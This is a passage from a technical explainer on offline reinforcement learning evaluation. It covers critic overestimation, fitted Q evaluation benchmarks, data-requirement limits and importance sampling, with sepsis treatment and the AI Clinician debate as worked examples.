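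For example, suppose the behaviour policy takes a certain action 10% of the time in every state, and a new policy always takes it. The penalty per step is $\alpha(1/0.1 - 1) = 9\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted total is 0.9/0.01 = 90. A policy that copies the behaviour policy has no penalty. If the new policy's true value is 100 and the copy's is 60, CQL's critic values them at 10 and 60, and so wrongly ranks the copy higher.

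CQL's underestimate was nearly six times as large on the medium-expert log as on the medium log, so no fixed correction would make its estimates accurate. A lower bound can still support a decision to deploy. If it holds and exceeds the return of the system already in use, the new policy is an improvement. But a low bound may mean only that the policy differs a lot from the log.

### Why ensemble members can share an error

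An ensemble is a set of critics that usually differ in their random starting weights. They are meant to agree where the log has plenty of data and disagree where it has little, so that taking the lowest estimate penalises unfamiliar actions. This works if their errors are independent. The lowest of ten estimates with independent standard normal errors is 1.54 too low on average, just as maximisation bias makes the highest 1.54 too high.

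The critics in an ensemble learn from the same log, and usually have the same architecture and training method, so they may all extrapolate in the same direction. The spread between their estimates reflects only the errors they don't share. Suppose each critic's error is a common +5 plus an independent standard normal term. The lowest of ten estimates is then still about 3.5 too high on average, and the lowest of a hundred is about 2.5 too high.

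Some methods make the critics' errors even more alike. BCQ trains both of its critics on a common target, so an error in the target reaches both. *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022) studies ensembles as a way to estimate uncertainty in offline reinforcement learning, and the independence of ensemble members is a central subject of the paper. A policy trained to maximise the lowest estimate adds to the problem, because it will tend to find the actions that every member overestimates.

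The Hopper results fit this explanation. If the twenty critics had made independent errors centred on the truth, their lowest estimate would have been too low, yet it was thousands too high on every log. Larger ensembles usually had smaller errors, but on the medium log the lowest estimate from ten critics was 1.12 trillion too high, compared with 438 million for the lowest from four.

Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* that the bias is reversed for costs, because a policy that seeks low predicted costs selects the actions whose costs the critic underestimates.

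### When critic values can still rank policies

In practice, the size of the overestimate differs between policies, so it can change their ranking. Picking the policy with the highest critic value also introduces maximisation bias a second time. Among thirty equally good policies whose estimates have independent standard normal errors, the highest estimate is about 2.04 too high on average. If one policy's critic diverged upwards, that policy would rank first even if it performed poorly.

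Critic values can still be informative, as Shen, Bi and colleagues (2026) found in *From Observation to Intervention*. They studied bus bunching, in which a late bus meets more waiting passengers and falls further behind while the bus after it catches up. An operator can even out the gaps by holding some buses at stops. Shen and colleagues trained policies to decide how long to hold each bus on a 43-stop loop route in Chengdu. The log contained 50 two-hour episodes in which no bus was held, so they treated unusually slow trips between stops as holds.

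*Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* made a much larger comparison of critic values with real returns. The researchers trained many policies with different settings, scored each by its average critic value in the last round of training, and then ran every policy for 100 episodes in a simulator.

The rank correlation between critic value and simulated return was 0.67. The policies formed two clusters, one with very low returns and one with returns mostly between −0.25 and −0.18, and the critic values separated the two. Among the five policies with the highest critic values, the standard deviation of the gaps between buses ranged from 98 to 125 seconds, compared with 96 seconds for the best policy. With the same amount of holding, four of the five gave more regular service than policies trained by trial and error in the simulator. An operator could therefore use the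 critic to cut a long list of policies down to five, then try each on the real route for a day, as Shen and colleagues suggest.

The critic values were still poor estimates of return. They tended to be too low, which Shen and colleagues attribute to a log made up mostly of low-reward situations. Much of the correlation probably comes from the gap between the two clusters, so it is little evidence of how well the critic ranks the good policies against each other.

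The conditions were also favourable. The discount factor was 0.9, so a constant error in the targets grows tenfold, compared with a hundredfold at 0.99. Each action was a single number between 0 and 1, and the artificial holds covered a wide range of actions because they came from random delays. The log and the test episodes came from the same simulator, which removed a source of error that a real bus route would add.

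Another way to compare finished critics is to ignore their value estimates. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (Zhao and Chen, 2026) does this for implicit Q-learning (IQL), which trains its critic only on logged actions. Besides $Q(s,a)$, IQL learns a value $V(s)$ for each state, which lies towards the upper end of the Q-values of the logged actions. A setting called the expectile level controls how far up. The best level depends on the task, and choosing it normally requires running the policies.

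Zhao and Chen's score uses the differences $Q(s,a) - V(s)$. It divides the average shortfall of the actions valued below $V(s)$ by the average distance of all actions from $V(s)$. This ratio exceeds 1 when the actions below $V(s)$ are further from it, on average, than those above, which Zhao and Chen regard as a sign that the critic separates out the better actions. A correctly fitted $V$ must also satisfy an equation that links these distances, and the score falls if the measured distances violate it.

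In one study, researchers trained five critics with different expectile levels on each of 18 benchmark tasks and derived a policy from each critic. They then checked which measurements on held-out transitions predicted how well the policies performed.

| Way of ranking the five critics | Average rank correlation with policy performance | Tasks where it picked the best critic |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.07 | 4 of 18 |
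| Training loss for $V$ | 0.27 | 5 of 18 |
| Highest expectile level | 0.32 | 5 of 18 |
| Score without the equation check | 0.46 | 11 of 18 |
| Full score | 0.60 | 14 of 18 |

The full score is much better than the loss. However, the held-out data came from a random split of individual transitions, which may make all the measurements look more reliable than they are on new episodes. Because the score is a ratio, it can't estimate a return. It also applies only to IQL-type critics, which avoid the main cause of overestimation because their training never uses the Q-value of an unlogged action. The result therefore doesn't show that the score could rank the runaway critics of the early Hopper experiments.

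### A robot evaluated only by its critics

*Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (Chu, Gottumukkala and Barhorst, 2025) bases its whole evaluation on critic values. The robot plays checkers with a person. It chooses a facial expression and makes the game harder or easier depending on the person's emotional state and the score. The reward is higher when the person looks happy and, to keep the game challenging, when the person is losing. The robot collected the log by choosing actions at random in sessions with five people. The log contains 232 steps and covers 63% of the 162 combinations of state and action.

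Chu and colleagues trained each of six algorithms with 48 combinations of settings. They averaged each critic's predicted return over the starting states and compared it with the average discounted return in the log, −1.36, which they called the ground truth. CQL came closest, with an average prediction of −0.39, and its best combination of settings came within 0.23 of the logged return. BCQ averaged 0.32. Neural fitted Q iteration, an older method, averaged 29.75 and reached 323.68 with one combination.

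The problem is that −1.36 is the return of the random policy that produced the log, and the trained policies were supposed to do better. If BCQ's policy really is worth the 0.32 its critic predicts, this comparison still counts the prediction as 1.68 too high. A critic gets a perfect score only by predicting that its trained policy does no better than random choices. Each run was also scored at the point in training where its prediction was closest to −1.36, so some of the agreement comes from choosing that point.

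A few of the predictions, including 323.68, are impossible. Rewards in this study lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so no policy can have a value above 100. The log's average return can't show which of the other predictions are accurate.

Chu and colleagues report no sessions in which a trained policy controlled the robot. It is therefore unknown whether any policy would do better than random choices, or which of the six algorithms produced the best policy. The five original sessions lasted 36 minutes on average, so testing one trained policy with five new players would have taken about three hours.

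## Re-estimating a policy's value with a separately fitted critic

A policy's own critic overstates the return largely because training picks the policy's actions for their high Q-values. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) freezes the trained policy and fits a new critic to the logged data solely to predict that policy's return. The new critic is not used to choose the policy's actions.

### How fitted Q evaluation works

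FQE turns evaluation into a series of ordinary regression problems:

1. Freeze the policy $\pi$ and start with a critic $Q_0$ that outputs 0 everywhere.
2. For each logged transition, compute the target $r + \gamma Q_k(s', \pi(s'))$, where $\pi(s')$ is the action the frozen policy would take in the next state. If the policy chooses at random, average over its possible actions. If the episode ended, the target is just $r$.
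3. Train the next critic, $Q_{k+1}$, to predict these targets from $s$ and $a$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $K$ rounds, then average the last critic over the $m$ starting states in the log:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} Q_K\big(s_0^{(j)}, \pi(s_0^{(j)})\big)$$

In the courtyard robot example, the estimate builds up over three rounds. Suppose the robot moves slowly in every logged episode, someone locks the door in one episode out of five, and the evaluated policy also moves slowly. The first round includes only immediate rewards, so the Q-values for the three steps are 2, 0 and 8. Regression produces the 8 by averaging the logged rewards of 10 and 0 across episodes. The second round gives 2, 7.2 and 8, and the third gives the true values, 8.48, 7.2 and 8.

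Each round therefore adds one more step of future reward, and stopping early leaves out the reward from later steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same reward at every step of an endless task, 50 rounds account for 39% of the discounted return and 100 rounds for 63%.

Most neural implementations update one network continuously rather than training a new critic to completion in each round. They compute the targets with a frozen copy of that network, which they refresh periodically, as *DT²* (2026) describes. The code in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* refreshes the copy every 100 updates.

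FQE can also estimate the behaviour policy's value if the evaluator replaces $\pi(s')$ with the next logged action. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) does this to compare learned ventilator settings with clinicians' decisions. The average return of the logged episodes estimates the behaviour policy's value directly, so a large gap between the two estimates would point to a fault in the fitting. Agreement is weaker evidence that the critic is well fitted, because it tests the critic only on actions that clinicians took.

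The basic method estimates a policy's average return. *A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends it to estimate the whole distribution of returns, which is useful when the worst episodes matter.

### The error it removes and the errors it keeps

A frozen policy cannot shift towards actions that the new critic overrates. If the new critic's errors were independent of the old one's, the maximisation bias would disappear.

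Some bias usually remains because both critics learn from the same log. If only a few patients in the log received a drug and they happened to recover, both critics will overrate the drug. Fitting the new critic to a held-out part of the log prevents the same chance recoveries from biasing both critics.

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) takes some of these precautions. It fits separate FQE models for each policy and keeps them apart from the critic that helps select treatments. It also averages three networks with different random starting weights, which reduces only the errors they don't share.

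Missing actions are a harder problem. In the A/B example, FQE still relies on the new network's output for going left at B. If the first network extrapolated too optimistically there, a second one with a similar architecture may well do the same.

A separately fitted critic's value estimates can also grow without bound. Tang and Wiens prevent this by clipping the targets to the range of possible returns, which is −1 to 1 in their sepsis simulator, but estimates within that range can still be wrong.

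### Three yardsticks for an estimator

To test an estimator, researchers run the policies in the environment and compare the estimates with the measured values. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) uses three measures. The true value of policy $i$ is $V_i$, its estimate is $\hat V_i$, and the number of policies is $n$.

- **Absolute error** is $|V_i - \hat V_i|$, usually averaged over the policies.
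- **Spearman rank correlation** is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Without ties it equals $1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$, where $d_i$ is the difference between a policy's true and estimated rank. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one and about 0 for a random one.
- **Regret@k**, introduced earlier, is the value a team gives up by trying only the $k$ policies with the highest estimates and keeping the best.

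Suppose two estimators score the same five policies:

| Policy | True value | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 20 | 60 | 22 |
| P2 | 35 | 75 | 33 |
| P3 | 50 | 90 | 52 |
| P4 | 65 | 95 | 78 |
| P5 | 80 | 130 | 70 |
| Mean absolute error | | 40 | 5.8 |
| Rank correlation | | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Regret@1 | | 0 | 15 |
| Regret@2 | | 0 | 0 |

Estimator A is off by at least 30 on every policy's value but ranks the policies perfectly. Estimator B is about seven times more accurate but swaps the top two policies, so a team that deployed B's first choice would lose 15 in value. The team would avoid that loss if it could try B's top two choices and keep the better one.

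But a perfect ranking isn't enough to decide whether to deploy a policy. If the system already in use has a value of 70, estimator A's estimates are above 70 for four of the five policies, but only P5 would actually improve on that system.

### The test on 2,560 policies

Much of the evidence for FQE comes from *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The researchers trained 256 policies on each of ten tasks and ran every policy for 100 episodes to measure its value. All the tasks were simulated, since measuring 2,560 policies on physical robots would have been impractical. Four tasks involved simple bodies, four involved a robot arm that handled objects, and two involved a humanoid with 56 degrees of freedom that had to move using images from its own camera.

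The policies came from three algorithms. Behaviour cloning imitates the logged actions. Critic-regularised regression (CRR) also imitates them, but gives more weight to those with high Q-values. D4PG trains its policy to maximise the critic's value estimate, with no constraint keeping its actions close to the logged ones. All three train their critics with the same rule, so differences in how well the critics predict returns come mainly from how the policies choose actions.

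The policies' own critics overestimated the return on all ten tasks. The overestimates were largest for D4PG and smallest for behaviour cloning. On the humanoid tasks, D4PG's policies appeared to be the best but were actually the worst.

The researchers then applied FQE to each policy, using the same log the policy had been trained on. This reduced the overestimation for every algorithm and in every group of tasks. For behaviour cloning and CRR, the rank correlation between FQE's estimates and the measured values exceeded 0.9 on most tasks, and regret@5 was often close to zero. A team that trained many CRR policies and tried the five that FQE ranked highest would therefore usually have found one of the best.

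In the hardest comparison, FQE still greatly overestimated the value of D4PG's policies on the humanoid tasks and ranked them poorly. The ranking across all three algorithms included those policies, so it was poor on these tasks too. FQE's good results therefore apply mainly to choosing among policies that stay close to the logged data. FQE is much less help to a team that wants to know whether an algorithm whose policies depart further from that data has done better.

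The researchers also compared ways of turning a critic into a score. Averaging the Q-values over starting states worked slightly better than averaging them over all logged states. Both worked better than a score based on how much higher the Q-values were in successful episodes than in the log as a whole.

### Benchmarks where the ranking breaks down

Fu and colleagues tested FQE and other estimators on two collections of tasks. The first draws on the RL Unplugged benchmark. Its logs record the entire training of trial-and-error agents, including their failures, and the evaluated policies were trained offline on those same logs. The second draws on D4RL, whose logs come from sources such as random movement, human demonstrations and single trained policies. Its evaluated policies were mostly trained separately by trial and error, so there is no particular reason to expect them to resemble the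 logged behavior.

Fu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.69 for the first collection and 0.25 for the second. On the D4RL tasks, one version of FQE still had the lowest absolute error and regret@1, but methods that reweight logged data ranked the policies better. No method came close to perfect on any measure in either collection.

*NeoRL* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2021) found much worse results with logs designed to resemble those of a working business. The policies that collected the data acted cautiously, with noise added to about a fifth of their actions, and the smallest logs had only 99 episodes. The paper tested FQE on nine logs from Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. Each test ranked hundreds of policies from several algorithms, saved during the second half of training.

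The average rank correlation was −0.005, and it was negative on five of the nine logs. On a scale where 0 is the worst policy in the set and 1 the best, FQE's top choice scored 0.09 on average, while a policy picked at random would have scored 0.43. The best of FQE's top five averaged 0.33, so trying all five on the robot and keeping the best would have done worse, on average, than picking one policy at random.

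Random errors can't explain why FQE's top choice was so much worse than a random one, so FQE must have given its highest estimates to some very bad policies. Some policies in the set had trained inside learned models of the environment, and some of these had failed completely. On the largest log from high-quality policies, the best policy from one such method had a return of 99, compared with 3,704 for plain imitation. Qin and colleagues don't show which policies FQE overrated, but failed policies that had drifted far from the log are likely candidates. Fu and colleagues saw a similar pattern on some of their tasks, where FQE severely overestimated poor policies.

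*Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared four standard estimators on 12 D4RL tasks. When the policies came from offline training, every estimator, including FQE, had a negative rank correlation on at least one task. This is weaker evidence against FQE than the Walker2d result, because each set contained only ten policies. The rank correlation of ten randomly ordered policies has a standard deviation of about 0.33, so an estimator with some skill could still have a negative correlation by chance.

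Jin and colleagues propose a different approach for organisations that have already deployed many policies and know how well each performed. They train a network to rank those known policies from the actions they would take in logged states, then use it to rank new ones. The method had no negative correlations on the offline-trained policies, but it had the highest correlation on only 5 of the 12 tasks. When the new policies came from the same training runs as the known ones, it had the highest correlation on 10. Unlike FQE, the method needs policies that have already been run. These experiments used 30 for training and 10 for validation, and measured each one's real performance over 100 episodes.

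### Coverage explains much of the disagreement

Tang and Wiens's sepsis experiment suggests that FQE can work even for algorithms that don't imitate the log, despite the D4PG results. They trained 96 policies with fitted Q iteration, which always picks the action with the highest Q-value and has no mechanism to keep it near the log. FQE ranked these policies with a correlation of 0.89, compared with less than 0.3 for the policies' own critics.

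The main difference is that the simulated doctors in the log chose among eight treatment combinations at random, over 10,000 validation episodes of at most 20 steps. The log therefore contained almost any action a policy might choose. Regret rose slightly when the researchers replaced the random doctors with near-optimal ones who chose at random only 10% of the time. It also tended to rise when they used fewer validation episodes.

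Coverage of the evaluated policy therefore seems to matter more than the type of algorithm. A policy can be well covered because it stays close to the logged behaviour or because the log itself is varied. The Walker2d experiments often met neither condition, since the logs were narrow and some of the policies were far from them. The mix of candidates also matters, because a few badly overrated policies can take the top places in the ranking even if FQE orders the rest sensibly.

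This suggests removing poorly covered policies before ranking the others, as *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* does for ventilator policies. The paper trains a network on the logged states and actions to measure how well the log covers each policy. For each algorithm, it keeps the 10% of saved policies with the best coverage, then picks the one with the highest FQE estimate. The filter may discard a policy that is both unusual and better than the clinicians, but FQE would have had little data for estimating such a policy's value anyway.

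Tang and Wiens filtered policies for a different reason, to save computation. FQE must fit a new series of networks for every policy, which can take longer than training the policy did. They first ranked all 96 policies with a faster method that reweights logged episodes, then ran FQE on the 24 ranked highest. The chosen policy's regret was comparable to or lower than when they ran FQE on all 96.

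### Choosing the settings of the evaluator

FQE has its own settings, such as network size, learning rate and number of rounds. A team would normally choose them by checking which give the most accurate estimates, but that requires the true values that FQE is supposed to estimate.

*Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* avoided tuning FQE by using one default configuration for every task. The researchers varied only the number of updates, and only on the simpler control tasks. The rankings changed little, although the estimates for D4PG on one task eventually diverged. The researchers call choosing FQE's other settings an open problem.

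The results of Fu and colleagues show how much the choice can matter. They ran two implementations of FQE with different loss functions and network designs. One predicts a single number and minimises squared error, while the other predicts a distribution of returns and averages it. Their median rank correlations over the nine RL Unplugged tasks were almost the same, 0.70 and 0.69, but they differed widely on individual tasks:

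| Task | Squared-error version | Distributional version |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, standing | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Finger, turning an object | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Fish, swimming | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Humanoid, running | −0.02 | 0.74 |
| Arm, inserting a peg | −0.48 | −0.23 |

On the running humanoid, one version ranked the policies fairly well and the other did no better than chance. A team with only logged data would have two conflicting rankings and no direct way to tell which was right. On the peg task, both versions ranked the policies backwards, so agreement between them wouldn't have shown that the ranking was right either.

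Accurate value estimates didn't guarantee an accurate ranking of policies. The distributional version had an average absolute error of about 10 on the finger task and 13 on the peg task, but its ranking was excellent on the finger task and worse than random on the peg task.

The recent paper *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* considered 24 configurations of FQE as a baseline and selected one for each of six environments, which resulted in four different configurations. Two used 50 rounds and two used 100, and the strength of regularisation, which discourages the network from fitting noise, varied by a factor of 100. Settings that suit one environment may therefore be a poor default for another.

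The Bellman-error methods described earlier, such as that of van der Laan and colleagues, are meant to make this choice from the log alone, but they aren't yet accurate enough to settle it. Errors in FQE can also spread into other tools. *DT²* uses FQE's estimates to decide which of two policies a learned simulator should favour, so the simulator would learn any wrong ranking.

### How the need for data can grow with the horizon

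Better settings can't always make up for a log that lacks the right states. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved that the amount of data needed to evaluate a policy can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Their result applies to every possible estimator, including FQE, and holds under assumptions that sound favourable:

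- Episodes last a fixed number of steps $H$, and each reward lies between −1 and 1.
- The evaluator knows $d$ features of every state and action, and the true Q-values of every policy are weighted sums of these features. The features have length at most 1.
- At each step, the log contains independent samples that vary as evenly as possible over all $d$ feature directions.

In supervised learning, the corresponding assumptions make accurate prediction possible with a moderate amount of data. But Wang and colleagues constructed a policy evaluation problem in which any estimator needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples to get within a constant error of the true value with 90% probability.

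Each step of the construction has $d/2$ ordinary states and one special state. The log covers the ordinary states evenly but contains no special states, and the policy starts in a special state. Only the assumption about features links the two kinds of state. It implies that the special state's value is $\sqrt{d/2}$ times the value of taking a certain action in an ordinary state. That action leads to the next step's special state, so the factor applies again at every step.

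With $d = 8$, the factor is 2. Over 10 steps, a difference in the average final reward grows by a factor of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ by the time it reaches the start. The policy's value is therefore 0 if the average final reward is 0, and 1 if the average is 1/1,024. The logged final rewards are always 1 or −1, so the evaluator must distinguish a fair coin from one with a tiny bias. This takes on the order of $4^{10}$ samples, or about a million. With 20 steps, it takes on the order of a trillion.

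FQE with a linear critic fails here because it multiplies sampling noise in the same way. With a million samples at the last step, the estimated reward still has an error of about 0.001, which becomes an error of about 1 in the policy's value. The estimate is correct on average over many logs, but it can be badly wrong for any one of them.

"Coverage" in this theorem means variety in the features, which is weaker than coverage of the states and actions. The concentrability coefficient is infinite because the log never contains the special states. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) shows that efficient evaluation is possible under the same assumption, that every policy's Q-values are linear, if the log consists of whole episodes and the coefficient is bounded.

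Wang and colleagues identify two other ways to avoid the exponential growth. One is to assume policy completeness, a stronger condition on the features. It requires that when FQE computes targets from any linear critic, the average target is also a weighted sum of the features, so the critic can represent the correct answer to each round of regression. This is hard to confirm from a log for states the log doesn't contain.

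The other is a small difference between the log and what the policy would do. Their bound on the squared error contains a product of factors, one for each step, that measure this difference. Over 20 steps, a factor of 1.1 per step comes to about 7, while a factor of 2 comes to about a million.

The theorem describes a worst case, so it doesn't prove that real tasks behave this badly. *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* (2021) tested for the same effect experimentally, using features from neural networks already trained on the task. Errors still grew substantially, and the estimates were stable only when the logged behaviour was very close to the evaluated policy's.

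## Reweighting logged episodes, with sepsis treatment as the worked case

Where the log has little data, FQE depends on how its critic extrapolates. Importance sampling (IS) needs no critic because it averages the observed returns of logged episodes, giving more weight to episodes that are more likely under the evaluated policy than under the behaviour policy.

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hospitals have records of thousands of past cases, which show both the appeal and the weaknesses of this method. Every few hours, doctors decide how much intravenous fluid to give a patient and how much of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) write that sepsis is the main cause of death in hospitals and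 that the best treatment is uncertain.

### Where the weights come from

Suppose doctors give a drug to a random 20% of patients, and the evaluated policy would give it to 80%. In a log of 100 patients, 16 of the 20 treated patients survive, and so do 40 of the 80 untreated ones. The policy would treat four times as many patients as the doctors did, so each treated patient counts as 0.8/0.2 = 4 patients. Each untreated patient counts as 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The estimated survival rate under the policy is (16 × 4 + 40 × 0.25)/100 = 74%.

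The same idea works for an episode with many decisions. An episode's probability is the probability of its starting state, multiplied by the policy's probability of each action and the environment's probability of each reward and next state. Changing the policy changes only the action probabilities, so everything else cancels in the ratio:

$$w = \frac{P_{\pi}(\text{episode})}{P_{\pi_\beta}(\text{episode})} = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

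Here $\pi$ is the evaluated policy, $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy, and $T$ is the number of decisions. With $n$ logged episodes whose returns are $G_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,G_i$$

Multiplying an episode's probability under $\pi_\beta$ by $w$ gives its probability under $\pi$, so the expected value of this estimate is $J(\pi)$. The evaluator doesn't need to know how patients respond to treatment.

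### Weighted and doubly robust estimates

An importance sampling estimate can still be far off for a single log. Suppose that by chance the doctors had treated 30 of the 100 patients, of whom 24 survived, along with 35 of the 70 untreated patients. Importance sampling then estimates a survival rate of (24 × 4 + 35 × 0.25)/100, or 105%. The weights add up to 137.5 instead of 100. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) corrects for this by dividing by the sum of the weights:

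$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This gives a survival rate of 76%. WIS estimates always stay within the range of the logged returns and usually vary less between logs. But they are biased when the log is small, and the bias shrinks as the log grows. With a single episode, the weight cancels, and the estimate is that episode's return whatever policy is being evaluated.

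Both versions can also weight each reward only by the actions that came before it, since later actions can't affect it. This reduces the variance when rewards arrive throughout an episode. Many sepsis studies give a single reward for survival at the end of the episode, so the weight on that reward still depends on every action.

A doubly robust (DR) estimate starts from a critic, usually one fitted by FQE, and uses the weighted episodes to correct it:

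$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat V(s_{i,0}) + \sum_{t}\gamma^t\,W_{i,t}\big(r_{i,t} + \gamma \hat V(s_{i,t+1}) - \hat Q(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})\big)\Big]$$

$W_{i,t}$ is the product of the probability ratios up to step $t$, and $\hat V(s)$ is the average of the critic's Q-values over the evaluated policy's actions. The inner bracket is the critic's TD error with the sign reversed. Suppose a critic predicts 90% survival with the drug and 50% without it for the original log of 100 patients. Its estimate for the policy is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82%. But only 80% of the treated patients survived, so the critic is 10 points too high for 20 patients who each have a weight of 4. The correction is −10 × 20 × 4/100 = −8 points, which brings the estimate back to 74%.

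If the action probabilities are correct, the correction removes the critic's errors on average. If the critic is correct, its TD errors average to zero, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. This is why the method is called doubly robust, but it offers no protection when both are wrong. If only a few episodes have substantial weight, the correction depends on those few, and the rest of the estimate comes from the critic.

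### What the estimates assume

Importance sampling requires coverage, which means that in each state the behaviour policy must sometimes take every action the evaluated policy might take. Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, note that without coverage the estimate is biased, because the outcomes of the missing actions never enter the average.

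The evaluator also needs the behaviour policy's probabilities. Hospital records show what doctors did, but not how likely they were to do it, so researchers fit a model to predict the doctors' choices. This model's errors multiply across decisions. If it puts the probability of each logged action 10% too low, the weight after 13 decisions is too large by a factor of $(1/0.9)^{13}$, or about 3.9.

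Matsson and Johansson (2021), in *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning*, compared several models of doctors' treatment choices on sepsis records. The best ones correctly predicted the doctors' choice among 25 dose combinations 62% of the time. They also used WIS in a sepsis simulator, where the true values were known, with a neural network as the model of the doctors. With returns of 1 for survival and −1 for death, the estimates were off by 0.40 on average, equivalent to misjudging the survival rate by 20 percentage points. Some of that error comes from the reweighting itself.

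The hardest assumption to check is that the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Statisticians call a missing influence of this kind an unmeasured confounder. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill in a way that doctors can see but nobody records. A drug raises survival from 40% to 50% in the severe cases and from 80% to 90% in the mild ones. Doctors give it to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

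In these records, 58% of treated patients survive, compared with 72% of untreated patients. Importance sampling would therefore estimate 58% survival for a policy of always giving the drug and 72% for never giving it. The true figures are 70% and 60%. Importance sampling on a larger log would produce the same wrong estimates, and so would FQE.

*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2021) reports learned policies that consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Doctors gave these patients vasopressors only about 40% of the time, and much less in the last ten hours. Families often decide, after talking to the doctors, to stop such measures, but the data didn't include those decisions. An algorithm can then attribute the death to stopping the drug when the patient was already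 dying.

### How few patients count

Because the weights can differ enormously, a large log may contain little usable evidence. The effective sample size (ESS) measures how much, as Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, explain:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If all the weights are equal, the ESS is the number of episodes. If ten episodes have a weight of 1 and an eleventh has a weight of 100, the ESS is 110²/10,010, or about 1.2.

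Deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state, have the smallest effective samples because a single disagreement with the doctors makes an episode's weight zero. Suppose such a policy agrees with the doctors half the time, independently at each decision, and a stay in intensive care involves 13 decisions. The chance of agreeing throughout is $0.5^{13}$, or 1 in 8,192. In a database of 19,275 patients, only two or three stays would match.

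Each matching stay would have a weight of 8,192. In a test set of 3,855 patients, the most likely number of matches is zero, which makes the plain IS estimate zero. If one stay matches and that patient survives, with a return of 100, the estimate is 8,192 × 100/3,855, or about 212, which is more than twice the highest possible value of 100.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) counted the patients whose treatment matched a learned policy in a database of this size. On average, 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a non-zero weight. That is more than the calculation suggests because short stays are easier to match. The matching patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action in each state matched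 only 167 patients, who stayed for six intervals on average. An estimate based on these patients may not apply to those who stay longer.

Evaluators often add some randomness to the policy so that no episode's weight is exactly zero. Komorowski and colleagues assumed that their policy would take its recommended action 99% of the time and another action the remaining 1%. If that 1% is split evenly among the other 24 actions, a single disagreement between the clinician and the policy makes an episode's weight about 2,400 times smaller, other things being equal. The few episodes that match the policy most closely therefore still dominate the estimate.

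### The AI Clinician and its critics

The policy Komorowski and colleagues evaluated this way is known as the AI Clinician. They trained it on intensive care records from a Boston hospital. They grouped patients' measurements into 750 states and doses of fluid and vasopressor into 25 combinations. Survival earned a reward of 100 and death −100. They built 500 versions from different random divisions of the data and chose the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its WIS estimate.

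They then tested this version on 79,073 admissions to other hospitals, which guards against picking a version that did well on the Boston data by chance. The median estimate was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. A value of 84.5 implies mortality of at most about 8%, and less for long stays because of discounting. Mortality in those hospitals was 16.4%, so for the estimate to be right, the policy would have had to prevent at least half the deaths.

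Jeter, Josef and colleagues noticed a warning sign in the original results, where a policy of giving no drugs also scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions (*Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2019).

Jeter and colleagues argued that importance sampling barely tests a policy on the hardest cases. When a very ill patient dies despite good care, the death lowers the doctors' score. If the policy would have treated that patient differently, importance sampling gives the episode almost no weight, so the death barely affects the policy's score. They also trained their own version of the policy on 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. Its estimated value was well above the doctors', yet for one patient it recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

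The developers responded in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They objected that Jeter and colleagues had trained a different model on a narrower group of patients, and that one patient's chart proves little. They agreed that the no-drug score was misleading, because WIS evaluates that policy only on the healthiest patients. But they denied that the AI Clinician's score was inflated in the same way, since it recommends more vasopressor than the doctors gave. They also reported that doctors had chosen the AI Clinician's recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states.

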